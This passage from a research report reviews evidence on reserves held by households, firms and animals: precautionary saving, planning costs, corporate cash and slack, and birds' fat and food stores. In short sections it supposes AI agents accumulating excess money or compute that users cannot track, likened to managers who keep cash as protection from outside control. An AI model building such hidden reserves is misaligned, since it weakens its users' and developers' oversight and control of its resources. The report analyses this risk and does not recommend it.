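| 100 | 3.6 | 13 |
| 500 | 7.1 | 28 |

Small planning costs lead to long gaps between plans but very little extra saving. Even without planning costs, someone on the same income would save about 53 dollars a quarter because of risk.

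A person who plans her saving has less reason to plan again than one who plans her spending. Her savings follow the plan exactly, and a temporary change in her pay has mostly passed before she would react to it. With the same figures, she would never revise a savings plan if planning cost more than 543 dollars. Reis finds that such people save less than those who plan their spending, and suggests that they make up about a third of Americans.

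The cost of planning may explain why people plan seldom, but probably not why a third of the population never plans. By his own figures, someone would prefer never to plan only if she would otherwise go more than 41 years between spending plans, and the formula then implies that each plan costs her well over 100,000 dollars.

### Savers who are unsure what they own

Luo, Nie and colleagues (2014), in *Rational Inattention and Dynamics of Consumption and Wealth in General Equilibrium*, limit how much information people can take in. A person in their model never knows her exact wealth, which includes her future income. New information removes only a share $\theta$ of her uncertainty about it each year. She therefore faces the usual risk to her income and a further risk that she has misjudged what she has. This multiplies her precautionary saving by

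$$\Gamma = \frac{\theta}{1-(1-\theta)(1+r)^2}.$$

With an interest rate of 3 per cent, a person who removes half of her uncertainty each year does about 6 per cent more precautionary saving than a fully informed person. Someone who removes only a tenth does more than twice as much as the fully informed person. Surveys of forecasts fit a share of about one half, but Luo and colleagues need about one tenth to match the spread of consumption and wealth among American households. They regard the true share as quite uncertain, so the effect could be small or large. Luo and Young (2010), in *Risk-Sensitive Consumption and Savings under Rational Inattention*, also find that inattention raises precautionary saving in households with a stronger dislike of risk.

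A whole population also may not save more, even if each person wants to. People in this model can save only by lending to each other, so their total saving is always zero. If they all become less attentive, they all want to save more, and the interest rate falls until they no longer do. It drops from 3.27 to 2.87 per cent as $\theta$ falls from 1 to 0.1. In an economy with capital such as factories, the capital stock would rise and the interest rate would fall less.

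Tutino (2008), in *The Rigidity of Choice*, gives the example of a man who wants lunch and does not know exactly how much money he has. Going to the bank to find out is too much trouble, so he looks in his wallet and buys a sandwich instead of sushi. In Tutino's model, a risk-averse person who is unsure of her wealth keeps her spending low until she has learned enough to be confident she can afford more. Her savings grow while she waits, and the more she dislikes risk, the longer she waits.

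After a temporary loss of income, Tutino's consumer cuts her spending at once and keeps it down for longer than a fully informed person would. The published version, *Rationally inattentive consumption choices* (Tutino, 2013), also finds that consumption reacts faster and more strongly to losses of wealth than to gains. But inattention does not keep savings high forever, because a consumer who feels comfortable may stop watching her balance and spend freely until she learns that the account is nearly empty.

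In the model in *Optimal Amount of Attention to Capital Income Risk and Heterogeneous Precautionary Saving*, households pay less attention to the risk in their investment income as they become richer. Their future income therefore seems more uncertain to them, so they save at higher rates.

### Savers who leave things out

The people in these models understand how little they know and save as a precaution. *Behavioral Macroeconomics Via Sparse Dynamic Programming* (Gabaix, 2023) describes an agent that decides using a simplified model of the world, giving little or no weight to some things that matter. Early in life it pays little attention to retirement and saves too little, but it saves progressively more as it gets older.

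Suppose a woman will earn 100 a year for 40 years and then receive a pension of 40 a year for 20 years. Savings earn no interest, and she wants to spend the same amount every year. She should spend 80 and save 20. But if she notices only a quarter of the coming fall in her income, she plans as if the pension will be 85, so she spends 95 and saves 5. If she realizes her mistake after 30 years, she has only 150 in savings and must cut her spending to 65 for the rest of her life.

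An agent that simplifies in this way could also ignore risk. In an earlier note, Gabaix lets the consumer replace a variable, such as his income, with its average. A saver who does this with an uncertain future income has no reason to save as a precaution. The logarithmic saver from the earlier examples would save nothing instead of 11.2 if she planned for her average income. Gabaix's consumer watches his income closely, so he would probably avoid this mistake, but he could easily ignore smaller or rarer risks, such as a broken boiler.

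A person can therefore be equally inattentive in Tutino's model and in Gabaix's but save too much in one and too little in the other, depending on whether her plan accounts for her own ignorance.

### How long it takes to learn a good rule

Someone who cannot work out a good plan might still find one by trial and error. Carroll tested this with the economist Todd Allen in 2001, using a simulated consumer who could not borrow and whose savings earned no interest. Her income each year was 1 most of the time, and 0.7 or 1.3 with a chance of one in five each. The exact best plan has no formula, but a simple rule comes very close to it. If she has $X$ available, including this year's income, she should spend

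$$1 + 0.233\,(X - 1.243),$$

or everything she has, if that is less. The 1.243 is her target, and the 0.233 is how strongly she returns to it. A consumer who knew the exact plan would pay only about a day's income to avoid switching to this rule, but about seven months' income to avoid a rule of spending everything.

Allen and Carroll gave their simulated consumers 400 versions of the rule, with different targets and different speeds of return. To judge a version, a consumer lived with it for some years, added up her satisfaction, and repeated this several times to average out her luck. Allen and Carroll counted a version as good if using it was no worse than losing 5 per cent of a year's income. Consumers who started with no savings and tried each version once for ten years needed 4,000 years in all and picked a good one 7 per cent of the time. With 50 trials of 50 years for each version,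 the search took a million years and succeeded 68 per cent of the time. With 200 trials, it took four million years and succeeded 86 per cent of the time. Even a consumer with only four versions to compare would need about 10,000 years.

Consumers learn this slowly because spending a little more today lowers wealth for many years, and luck makes the effect hard to see. They could probably learn faster from regret, as the students in the investment experiment seemed to, by raising their reserve a little after each lean year.

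Allen and Carroll suggested that people might learn their saving habits from each other. Yıldızoğlu, Sénégas and colleagues tested this in simulations in *Learning the optimal buffer-stock consumption rule of Carroll* (2014). They found that neither trial and error nor imitation led to satisfactory behaviour. Their agents did better when they formed expectations from a mental model that they kept revising, which is closer to planning.

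### Saving in the laboratory

People learn much faster than Allen and Carroll's simulated consumers, presumably because they can think about the problem instead of testing rules blindly. In an experiment that the economists Alexander Brown, Zhikang Eric Chua and Colin Camerer published in 2009, each participant lived through several simulated lifetimes with an uncertain income. Participants saved too little at first but learned to save close to the best amount within four lifetimes, or within one or two when they could also learn from other people's decisions.

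In an earlier experiment, published in 2003, Parker Ballinger, Michael Palumbo and Nathaniel Wilcox arranged participants in "families" of three generations, and each generation could watch and talk to the one before it. The third generation made better saving decisions than the first. Imitation helped much more here than in the simulations of Yıldızoğlu and colleagues, perhaps because people can explain their choices to each other as well as copy them.

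In *Rationally Inattentive Consumer*, Civelli, Deck and colleagues tested inattention directly by having participants choose how much to consume without knowing their income. Participants could first make an effort to learn more about it. Their choices largely agreed with the theory of limited attention. This is some evidence that people can allow for what they do not know, at least when an experimenter has pointed it out.

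Brown, Chua and Camerer also tested self-control in a second study. They made participants thirsty and paid them in sips of a drink. Those who drank immediately overspent more than those who drank after a delay. The researchers estimated that immediate drinkers valued later drinks at 60 to 70 per cent of what a consistently patient person would. This tendency to give extra weight to the present is called present bias. Unlike poor planning, it does not disappear with practice at the calculation.

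In these experiments, limited planning mostly led people to save too little. But the participants started with little or no reserves, and the best strategy was to build them up. A participant who started with more than they needed might have saved too much instead.

### Planning and wealth in surveys

Household surveys also link planning with greater wealth. *Wealth Accumulation and the Propensity to Plan* (Ameriks, Caplin and Leahy, 2002) studied members of TIAA-CREF, an American pension provider mainly for teachers and academics. According to Reis, about a quarter of the households had no financial plan, and those households had significantly less wealth. The economist Annamaria Lusardi found a similar pattern among Americans over 50, a third of whom had hardly thought about retirement. In a Dutch survey, people who planned further ahead saved more, but the difference was not statistically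 significant.

Planning may not be the cause of greater wealth, because people with more money have more to plan. Ameriks and his co-authors tried to address this by using two traits that might make planning easier but should not directly affect wealth, namely whether people usually plan their holidays and how confident they are in their mathematical skills. People with these traits spent more time on financial plans and were wealthier. But someone who books her holidays early may also pay her bills on time and be better at her job, and someone good at mathematics may earn more or invest better, so these traits do not isolate the effect of planning.

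Patience is another possible explanation, since patient people might both plan and save. But Ameriks and colleagues found that the tendency to plan was unrelated to survey measures of people's patience or their wish to leave money to their heirs. It was strongly related to how carefully households monitored their spending. In the published version, Ameriks, Caplin and Leahy (2003) suggest that planners may accumulate more because they control their spending better, in which case part of what looks like skill at planning is self-control.

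In their survey, households that had kept the same plan for longer had significantly more wealth. This fits Reis's prediction that people save more when they go longer between plans. But households with older plans have also had more time to carry them out, so this is weak evidence that inattention made them more cautious.

Self-control problems can also make people save too much. In *Measuring Self Control Problems*, Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues surveyed highly educated adults and found, as expected, that those with poor self-control tended to have less wealth. But a significant group spent less than they thought they should and became wealthy as a result. These people may be tempted by future wealth, as described earlier, and are probably more common in an educated sample than in the general population.

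### Do households save too little?

Many households hold small reserves. In the Federal Reserve's 2024 survey of American households, 55 per cent of adults had set aside enough for three months' expenses. Sixty-three per cent would pay an unexpected 400-dollar bill with cash or its equivalent, including a credit card paid off at the next statement.

A small reserve does not prove that a household has planned badly. A low income leaves little to put aside, and public insurance reduces the need for savings. An impatient household may also be following the theory exactly, since its buffer-stock target can be low. For the consumer in Allen and Carroll's example, the best rule is to keep about three months' income in reserve. Carroll has noted that in American surveys from the early 1960s to 1998, the typical household under 50 held between a few weeks' and a few months' income, not counting its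 home.

The economists John Karl Scholz, Ananth Seshadri and Surachai Khitatrakun argued in 2006 that few Americans save too little for retirement. They calculated how much wealth each household in a survey of older Americans should have had in 1992 if it had planned optimally, given its earnings, pension, Social Security and possible medical costs. Fewer than 20 per cent of the households had less, and most of the shortfalls were small.

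If the economists had assumed that households were more patient, the optimal amounts would have been larger and more households would have fallen short. The result also does not show that these households planned well. Employers and the government do much of Americans' retirement saving for them, so a household can come close to the optimal amount without thinking about it.

Erik Hurst's research on American households suggests that a smaller group does plan badly. According to Reis, Hurst found that people who reached retirement with little wealth cut their spending more when they retired. Earlier in life, their spending had also followed predictable changes in income. Hurst concluded that living hand to mouth could explain this pattern, but borrowing limits, precaution and habit could not. We can't tell from the pattern whether these people never made a plan or repeatedly made plans and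 broke them.

### Which of these limits would an AI agent share?

Some of the reasons people save would be weaker for an AI agent. Tutino's consumer keeps spending low while finding out how much they have. An AI agent could check its bank balance or remaining computing budget with almost no effort, so it would not need to do this. It would still be uncertain about future tasks and prices, and if it knew how uncertain it was, it would have the same reason as a person to save as a precaution.

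An agent that pays for its own computation might still go for long periods without planning, as in Reis's model, if each plan cost it 30 dollars. The model suggests that it would then hold a slightly larger reserve, but only if it planned its spending and let its balance absorb surprises. An agent told to save a fixed sum each month and spend the rest would behave like Reis's hand-to-mouth savers.

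No person could spend four million years learning by trial and error, but a computer could easily simulate Allen and Carroll's simple economy for that long. An AI agent could therefore learn a good reserve rule this way, provided that its simulation resembled the world it worked in. If real setbacks were larger or lasted longer than simulated ones, it would learn to keep too little in reserve. Copies of an agent could also share what they learned more quickly than the families in Ballinger's experiment, though they would share mistakes as well.

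The evidence about self-control applies least to AI agents. An AI agent has no thirst, and a system that discounts the future at a constant rate has no present bias, although it may be very impatient. Evidence that people save too little because they are tempted is therefore no reason to expect the same of an AI agent, although an agent could acquire human spending habits by imitating people's decisions in its training data.

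An AI agent could easily make the kind of simplification Gabaix describes. Any agent with limited computation has to leave something out of its model, and it may leave out the rare disasters that a reserve is for. It would then hold too small a reserve and not notice the problem until the reserve ran out.

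## Do firms hold spare resources because they cannot foresee?

Companies can spend far more on planning than households can, but they cannot foresee everything either. Richard Cyert and James March built a theory of the firm around this limit in their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. It is the clearest theory in which firms use a reserve in place of foresight and calculation.

### Organizational slack

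Cyert and March belonged to the same group of researchers as Herbert Simon. According to *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School* (2009), the group applied the idea of bounded rationality to organizations as well as individuals. Cyert and March described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, customers and suppliers, who want different things and will leave if they get too little. Organizational slack is the difference between what the firm has and what it must pay out to keep them all. Slack can be idle money, but also generous wages, high dividends or prices lower than customers would be willing to pay.

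In standard theory, slack is zero in equilibrium, because a firm that maximises profit pays nobody more than it must to keep them. Cyert and March thought that slack builds up without anyone planning it, since people's demands rise more slowly than the firm's income when business is good. A firm might take in 110, need 100 to keep everyone, and spend the other 10 on bonuses and a comfortable headquarters. If its income falls to 102, it can cut 8 from these extras without anyone leaving, even if its managers neither foresaw the bad year nor meant to prepare for it.

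Slack also means managers don't have to resolve every conflict. A sales department may want the firm to stock every product, while the production department wants to make only a few in large batches. If the firm can tolerate some waste, each department can follow its own rule and nobody has to work out which is better for the whole firm. Cyert and March also observed that firms avoid forecasting distant events and deal with problems as they come up. This is much easier for a firm with enough spare resources to absorb its mistakes.

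The exchange between reserves and planning can be worked out in a simple case. Suppose a factory makes 100 units a week and customers order either 80 or 120, with equal chance. The manager keeps a stock and leaves the production schedule alone until the stock has either run out or doubled. She then plans a special run or a pause to bring it back to where it started. If she starts with 40 units, this happens every four weeks on average, and if she starts with 80, every 16 weeks. In general, a stock of $k$ lots of 20 units lets her go $k^2$ weeks without planning. If each new plan costs $K$ and each lot costs 1 a week to store, her weekly cost is

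$$\frac{K}{k^2} + k,$$

which is lowest when $k = (2K)^{1/3}$. A manager whose plans cost 4 should hold 40 units, and one whose plans cost 32 should hold 80. Merton Miller and Daniel Orr derived a similar cube-root rule in 1966 for a firm's cash, where the cost is that of moving money in and out of the account.

Limited planning therefore raises the reserve in this example, but not by much, since the cost of planning must rise eightfold to double the reserve. The manager also works out the best stock to hold, which Cyert and March's managers do not. Their theory shows how an organization could end up with a reserve without anyone recognizing its value, and the third step of the argument about bounded agents depends on this possibility. But the process does not ensure that the reserve is the right size.

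Slack does not necessarily make the organization as a whole more powerful. Friedberg, in *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*, describes it as hidden reserves that let members escape management's constraints. A department that quietly keeps two spare engineers has more freedom, but the chief executive has less control over it.

### How much cash firms hold

Generous wages and spare engineers are hard to measure because accounts do not list them as slack, so economists have mostly studied cash. Opler, Pinkowitz and colleagues (1999), in *The determinants and implications of corporate cash holdings*, examined listed American firms from 1971 to 1994, excluding financial firms and utilities. They divided each firm's cash and easily sold securities by its other assets. The median ratio was about 6 per cent, but the mean was 17 per cent because some firms held a great deal.

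Like buffer-stock savers, firms tended to return to a target cash ratio. When the researchers used a firm's average over the previous five years as its target, firms closed about a third of the gap each year. But this explained only 8 per cent of the variation in how cash ratios changed, and a more elaborate target explained 14 per cent. Large firms and firms with high credit ratings held less cash, presumably because they could easily raise money when they needed it.

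Opler and colleagues measured risk by how much the cash flows of firms in an industry had varied over the previous 20 years. In most of their estimates, a firm at the 75th percentile of industry risk held roughly 5 to 14 per cent more cash than a similar firm at the 25th. But when they compared each firm only with itself over time, the same increase in risk went with nearly 10 per cent less cash. One possible explanation is that industries became riskier partly because new, riskier firms joined them with a lot of cash, while the older firms did not build up their own reserves.

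### Why cash ratios rose

Bates, Kahle and Stulz (2009), in *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash*, found that the average ratio of cash to total assets among American industrial firms more than doubled between 1980 and 2006. By 2006, the average firm had enough cash to repay all its debts, so the cash was not simply borrowed money. Bates and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to riskier cash flows and to firms spending more on research and holding less inventory and fewer unpaid customer bills.

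The fall in inventories matters for the claim about bounded agents. Parts in a warehouse are a specialised reserve, and a firm with better information about orders and deliveries can manage with fewer of them. If that is part of the reason inventories fell, firms became better planners and held less of this reserve while holding more cash, the most general-purpose reserve.

Later research has put more weight on the changing mix of listed firms. John Graham and Mark Leary reported in 2018 that the average cash ratio had risen since 1980 because health and technology firms joined the stock market with large cash balances, while the ratios of individual firms stayed flat or fell. Suppose that established firms hold 10 per cent of their assets in cash and new technology firms hold 40 per cent. If the new firms grow from none of the market to two fifths of it, the average rises from 10 to 22 per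 cent, although no firm has changed its policy.

Many of these newcomers also lose money. The share of listed American firms with negative cash flow from operations rose from 9 per cent in 1979 to over 30 per cent in several later years. A firm that expects losses needs cash even if it can predict them exactly. A drug company that will spend 25 million dollars a year for four years before it has anything to sell needs 100 million. If the work might take six years, it needs 150 million to be safe, and only the extra 50 million is due to its limited ability to predict. Data on cash ratios do not separate the two amounts.

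Taxes explain some of the cash held by multinational companies. The United States used to tax many foreign profits only when a company brought them home. In 2007, Fritz Foley and three co-authors found that companies facing a higher tax on bringing profits home held more cash, and held it abroad, in the subsidiaries where the tax would have been highest. A company saving for emergencies would have little reason to choose those places, so the location of the cash helps distinguish tax avoidance from precaution. The tax cannot explain the reserves of firms with no foreign profits, and Congress abolished most of it in 2017.

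### Managers who keep the money

The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with more cash than good projects tend to keep it when they should return it to shareholders. Opler and colleagues give several reasons why they might. Managers may worry more about the firm's risks than shareholders do. Cash also lets them invest without asking banks and investors for money, including in projects those funders would refuse. This is the corporate behaviour closest to what worries people about AI agents, because the manager values the reserve as protection from outside control. She would want it even if she could predict the firm's future perfectly.

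Opler and colleagues estimated how much cash each firm would hold given its size, risk, growth prospects and other features, and called anything above that excess cash. If managers hoard cash for projects of their own, firms with a lot of excess cash should invest much more. But among firms with excess cash, the average excess rose from 1 per cent of other assets in the lowest quarter to 58 per cent in the highest, while investment in plant and equipment rose only slightly.

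The researchers found that when firms fell from the top quarter for excess cash to the bottom quarter in a single year, the cash had mostly covered losses, as Cyert and March would expect of a reserve. On average, these firms' operating losses that year were about 10 per cent of their assets other than cash, up from 6 per cent the year before. Their investment hardly changed, and their spending on acquisitions rose by about 1 per cent of those assets.

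Other results in the same study fit Jensen's explanation better. For each dollar of surplus, a firm below its target added 12 to 17 cents to its cash, while a firm above its target added 24 to 36 cents. A household following the buffer-stock rule would instead start spending the excess. Among firms that entered the top quarter for excess cash and remained in the data, 39 per cent were in that quarter five years later. Opler and colleagues conclude that firms which do well accumulate more cash than they would if managers served only the shareholders. They also cite Jarrad Harford, who found that cash-rich firms were more likely to buy other companies, and that these purchases were more likely to make their shareholders poorer.

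Amy Dittmar, Jan Mahrt-Smith and Henri Servaes found in 2003 that companies in countries with weak legal protection for shareholders held up to twice as much cash as those in countries with strong protection. This is good evidence that shareholders' control over managers affects how much cash firms hold. It is less likely to explain the rise in American firms' cash holdings after 1980, and Bates and colleagues found no consistent evidence that conflicts between managers and shareholders contributed to that rise.

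### Does slack help?

Slack, or spare resources, could help a firm by letting people try things that may not work. *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?* (Nohria and Gulati, 1997) describes a disagreement over whether slack helps innovation. Supporters think it allows experiments that might lead to important innovations, while opponents think it weakens the incentive to innovate and encourages wasteful research.

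The two views can both be right at different amounts of slack. Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, used data on 264 departments of two multinational companies to test whether slack encourages experiments but also makes people less disciplined about dropping bad ones. They report that innovation was highest at an intermediate amount of slack.

A later study of American listed firms from 1993 to 2011 found a similar pattern for financial slack and spending on research, even during downturns. But a firm can spend a lot on research and discover little. *Organizational slack*, which covers 529 Taiwanese technology companies from 1997 to 2005, found the opposite pattern for company performance, with firms that had moderate slack doing worst. The results probably differ partly because the studies measured different things. Slack can mean idle cash, spare staff or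 a larger budget than a department needs, and a firm may use one of these well and another badly.

In a 2004 meta-analysis of 66 studies, Francis Daniel and his co-authors found that firms with more slack tended to have better financial results. Part of this link could arise because successful firms have more money left over. Opler and colleagues found that firms with excess cash had done well in the preceding years and firms short of cash had done poorly.

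### What limits a firm's reserve

Poor planning may make a firm want a larger reserve, as Cyert and March's theory suggests, but it may also cause losses that use the reserve up, so poor planners may not hold more. The studies of corporate cash cannot show which effect is larger because they measure how much a firm's income varies, not how well its managers plan. They would class a badly run drug company and a well-run one as equally risky if their incomes were equally volatile.

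Shareholders can limit a reserve that has grown too large. In 1996, after the investor Kirk Kerkorian tried to take over the car maker Chrysler, the company agreed to return any cash and marketable securities above 7.5 billion dollars to its shareholders, and he agreed to stop his attempts for five years. A large reserve can make a takeover more likely, since the buyer gets the money. Competition also limits reserves, because idle cash usually earns less than a good investment, so a firm that holds far too much may fall behind its rivals. A firm that holds too little may fail in a bad year, so competition can push firms towards sensible reserves even if no manager has calculated them.

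An AI agent may face neither limit. Developers select systems mainly for how well they do their tasks, and an agent that held too much could still do well if someone else paid for what it held. Its users could set a budget and take back whatever was left, as shareholders do, but they would have to know what it had. Opler and colleagues expect managers to hold excess cash when a firm has many small shareholders, because none is large enough to challenge them. An agent with thousands of users, each paying a few dollars, would be in much the same position unless its developer tracked its holdings for them.

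## What do animals' fat reserves and food stores show?

A great tit can't work out how much fat it needs to survive a January night, yet small birds put on fat in winter. In the past, birds that carried too little fat often starved, and birds that carried too much were easier for hawks to catch. Living birds have therefore inherited the habits of those that carried a reasonable amount. Animals are a good test of the third step of the argument, that bounded agents act on the value of reserves, because they can plan very little and, as far as anyone knows, do not understand why a reserve helps them.

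### Starvation and predation

Fat lets a bird last longer without food, but Lima (1986) points out in *Predation Risk and Unpredictable Feeding Conditions* that it also increases the risk from predators. A heavier bird uses more energy, so it spends more time feeding in the open, and it is probably slower to escape a hawk. The bird most likely to survive the winter therefore has intermediate fat reserves, smaller than would be best if starvation were the only danger.

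*The value of fat reserves and the tradeoff between starvation and predation* (1990), by the biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston, calculates the best fat reserve for a 19-gram songbird. In a range of models, the chance of starving falls roughly exponentially as reserves grow, so each extra gram of fat lowers that chance by less than the one before.

A simple version has a formula. Suppose that a bird carrying $L$ grams of fat has a chance of $e^{-L/h}$ of starving during the winter, and that each gram adds $b$ to the chance that a hawk catches it. Its total risk of death is then about

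$$e^{-L/h} + bL,$$

which is lowest when $L = h\ln\frac{1}{hb}$. If $h$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.02, the best reserve is 3.9 grams, and the bird has about a 10 per cent chance of dying. If there are twice as many hawks, so that $b$ is 0.04, the best reserve falls to 3.2 grams. If colder weather makes the bird use its fat twice as fast, so that $h$ is 2, the best reserve rises to 6.4 grams.

A bird stops adding fat because every gram makes it easier to catch, however much it values the future. The household, by contrast, stopped saving because it was impatient, and a patient enough one might never stop. Money in a bank has no weight, so an AI agent that held money would face a limit like the bird's only if a large holding exposed it to some danger, such as people noticing the money and taking it away.

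Lima's simulations predict that birds will be heavier when food is abundant, while McNamara and Houston's model predicts that they will carry more fat when food is harder to find. Abundant food makes it safer to put on fat, because the bird spends less time exposed to predators, but it also makes fat less necessary. We therefore cannot tell from theory alone whether scarcity will make an animal hold larger reserves.

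### What happened when the hawks came back

Farm pesticides such as DDT greatly reduced the number of sparrowhawks in Britain from the late 1950s, and the hawks recovered after governments restricted these chemicals. *Predation risk and the cost of being fat* (Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins, 1995) used this natural experiment to compare the weights of British great tits since 1950 with the numbers of sparrowhawks, their main predator. The tits were heavier while hawks were scarce and became lighter when the hawks returned.

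Gosler and his co-authors found that individual tits had adjusted their own weight, so hawks eating the fattest birds cannot fully explain this change. The birds' inherited habits must include some response to danger. Other conditions also changed over these decades, and evidence from one country cannot rule them all out. However, *Winter body mass and over-ocean flocking as components of danger management*, a study of a small wading bird, reports that other researchers have found falling winter fat in both shorebirds and forest birds and linked it to the recovery of birds of prey.

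It is less certain how a little extra fat puts a bird in danger. *Diurnal mass gain strategies and perceived predation risk*, which tracked the weights of wild great tits through the day, notes that recent flight studies had not found that weight changes of less than 10% slowed a bird's escape. Gaining fat could still be dangerous because the bird has to spend time in the open to do it.

### Birds that cannot count on their food

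The other half of the trade-off is the risk of going hungry. *Food insecurity as a driver of obesity in humans* (Nettle, Andrews and Bateson, 2016) develops the insurance hypothesis, which holds that people and many other animals have evolved to store more fat when they receive signs that their access to food is insecure.

In their model, an animal uses one unit of energy in each period and finds food with chance $p$. When it finds food, it can eat up to ten units. It always starves with no reserves, starves half of the time with one unit, and never starves with two. Extra weight gradually raises its risk of dying from other causes. Nettle and colleagues find the best policy by working backwards from the last of 100 periods.

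If the animal always finds food, it should eat only when its reserves fall to two units. It should start eating at four units if $p$ is 0.8 and at seven if $p$ is 0.4. The chance of three periods in a row without food is under 1 per cent when $p$ is 0.8 and about 22 per cent when $p$ is 0.4. The animal knows $p$ exactly but not whether it will find food tomorrow, so the model, like most of the economic models, limits the animal's ability to predict but not its ability to plan.

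Comparisons between species support the hypothesis. Rogers (1987), in *Predation Risk and Fasting Capacity*, compared small American birds that feed in trees in winter with others that feed on the ground, where snow can suddenly cover their food. In all four of his data sets, the birds with less predictable food carried more visible fat. Species differ in many other ways, so experiments are more convincing, even though Rogers also compared birds with similar physiology.

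Nettle and colleagues describe several experiments. In one, researchers gave captive greenfinches the same total amount of food either freely or at unpredictable times of day. Ten of the 11 birds gained weight on the unpredictable schedule. Starlings also gained weight when researchers took their food away for unpredictable periods. In flocks of willow tits, low-ranking birds, which others can push away from food, carried the most fat. They lost weight when researchers removed the dominant birds, so fat reserves can also protect a bird when rivals keep it from food.

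But a larger reserve does not always mean that an animal has gathered more. Bateson, Andrews and colleagues (2021), in *Food insecurity increases energetic efficiency, not food consumption*, report four experiments in which starlings gained weight over one or two weeks of insecure food while eating less, so the birds must have been using less energy. Some of the saving may come from reduced maintenance of the body. In *Exposure to food insecurity increases energy storage and reduces somatic maintenance*, Andrews, Zuidersma and colleagues (2021) kept 69 young starlings for 19 weeks and removed the food of about half of them for five hours a day, at varying times, on five days a week. These birds had more fat at the end than the others, but feathers that the researchers had plucked grew back more slowly.

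These starlings responded to food insecurity by putting less into their feathers and storing more fat, without eating more. This suggests that a bounded agent can build a larger reserve without seeking more resources.

The weight gains were also uneven. In the 19-week experiment, the insecure birds were about 2 grams heavier than the others in the last week, but weighed almost the same in weeks five and eight. The average difference over the whole period could have been due to chance.

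### Is it hunger or surprise?

Most of these experiments cannot separate the effect of losing food from the effect of not knowing when it will happen, and the claim about bounded agents depends on the second effect. Parker, Nolan and colleagues (2025) tested this second effect on 16 starlings in *Ability to predict irregular periods of food depriviation improves body-weight regulation*. Every bird lost its food for five hours on 16 of 32 days, at irregular times. For half of the birds, the inside of the food bowl turned green for an hour before the food disappeared. The other birds saw green bowls just as often, but the colour did not predict when their food would disappear.

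The birds with a warning ate less during that hour, although the researchers had expected them to eat more. They still lost less weight while the food was gone, so they were probably preparing by using less energy. When the food returned, they ate less than the other birds and regained less weight. Their weight was steadier overall, and steadiest in the birds that responded most to the green bowl.

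The birds without a useful warning were heavier once the researchers allowed for how recently each bird had gone hungry. But both groups gained weight at about the same rate, an average of 1.4 grams over the 32 days, although the researchers had predicted that the unwarned group would gain faster. This is fairly weak support for the idea that poor prediction leads to larger reserves, particularly as there were only eight birds in each group. Parker and her co-authors suggest they may have weighed the birds too rarely to detect a difference.

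The hour's warning was useful because the starlings could respond by using energy more slowly. A starling that could not do this would need nearly as much fat as a bird with no warning. Better prediction reduces the need for a reserve only if the agent can respond to what it predicts.

### Stores that have to be found again

Some birds hide food instead of carrying it all as fat. According to *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae*, a review of research on tits and chickadees, this family has two entirely different ways of surviving the winter, and the species that hide food differ in cognitive abilities from those that do not. Hidden food does not slow a bird down when a hawk attacks. Brodin (2000), in *Why do hoarding birds gain fat in winter in the wrong way?*, argues that hoarders can therefore safely carry less fat. They can also stay light for most of the day and fatten quickly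 by collecting stored food late in the afternoon.

The disadvantage of hoarding is that the animal has to remember where its food is. In 2002, the biologists Vladimir Pravosudov and Nicola Clayton compared black-capped chickadees from Alaska and Colorado. On the shortest day, the sun is up for about five and a half hours in Anchorage and more than nine at the Colorado site, so an Alaskan bird has less time to feed and a longer night to survive.

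*Alaska chickadees outsmart their Colorado cousins*, an article from the University of Alaska Fairbanks's Geophysical Institute, describes how Pravosudov compared chickadees from the two states. He caught 15 birds around Anchorage and 12 in Colorado, and kept them all on the same food and hours of daylight for 45 days. He then tested eight from each place in a room with 70 holes where they could hide food. The Alaskan birds hid more food and remembered its location more accurately. They also had a larger hippocampus, a part of the brain important for spatial memory, with more neurons in it.

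Two populations are too few to prove that harsh winters caused the difference. Later research on black-capped chickadees from more places also found a larger hippocampus in birds from harsher northern climates. It is still unclear how much of the difference is inherited, because hiding a lot of food may enlarge the hippocampus, and 45 days in a laboratory might not reverse that.

The chickadees that stored the most were also the best at using what they stored. This fits the two-tool example, in which a general tool was worth less to an agent that used it badly. A moderately forgetful bird should hide more seeds than it needs, like the agent that bought extra fuel because its attempts often failed, but a very forgetful bird should rely on fat, which it doesn't have to find again.

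### When a hungry bird should gamble

A bird with too little in reserve may do better to take risks. Suppose it must eat 30 seeds today to survive the night. One patch always yields 25 seeds, and another yields either 15 or 35 with equal chance. The average is the same, but the bird will die if it feeds at the first patch and has an even chance of surviving at the second. If it needed only 20 seeds, it would survive at the first patch and have only an even chance at the second.

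The biologist David Stephens summarized this reasoning in 1981 as the energy-budget rule. An animal should avoid variable rewards if it expects to have enough food and prefer them if it expects to fall short. If animals follow the rule, whether uncertainty makes them more or less cautious depends on how much food they already have.

Early experiments seemed to support the rule. *Both the past and the present affect risk-sensitive decisions* (2010), a study of hummingbirds, describes one with dark-eyed juncos, which are small American birds. The juncos preferred a constant reward when they were taking in more energy than they used, had no preference when the two were equal, and preferred a variable reward when they were running short.

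Later evidence has been much less favourable. Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden reviewed the research in 2013 and found that most studies had not observed the predicted switch from avoiding risk to seeking it. The share of such studies had grown over time, even though journals probably prefer to publish positive results. They also concluded that there had been no good reason to expect the first experiments to support the rule, mainly because of the theory's implausible assumption that the animals knew all the probabilities. A bird in a cage has to learn from a limited number of visits how much each feeder gives and how often. They therefore recommend replacing the assumption with realistic models of how animals learn.

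*On the origin of risk sensitivity* (2015) partly defends the rule, arguing that it should hold only when an animal expects to end the day close to the amount it needs to survive the night. Suppose a bird's total for the day follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 5 units at a steady patch and 10 at a variable one. If it expects to finish 5 units above what it needs, its chance of starving is 16 per cent at the steady patch and 31 per cent at the variable one. If it expects to finish 30 units above, the variable patch adds only about one chance in 700 of starving. If it expects to finish 30 units below, it will almost certainly die at either patch. Natural selection can favour switching patches only where the choice affects survival, and many laboratory animals may never have been close enough to starving for it to do so.

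The insurance hypothesis has fared better than the energy-budget rule, although its model also assumes that the animal knows the odds. It has probably done better because an animal needs only a rough sense of how often food runs out to store more fat when food is unreliable. To choose when to gamble, an animal must compare two sets of odds with its own needs. Evidence that animals manage reserves well therefore doesn't show that they make other decisions about risk well.

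### Simple rules in new conditions

A good rule for reserves can be simple. *Fatness and fitness*, another model of starvation and predation, shows that an animal that can switch between activities without extra danger should have a single threshold for its reserves. It should seek food when its reserves are below the threshold and stay safe when they are above it. The threshold is hard to set because the best one depends on conditions.

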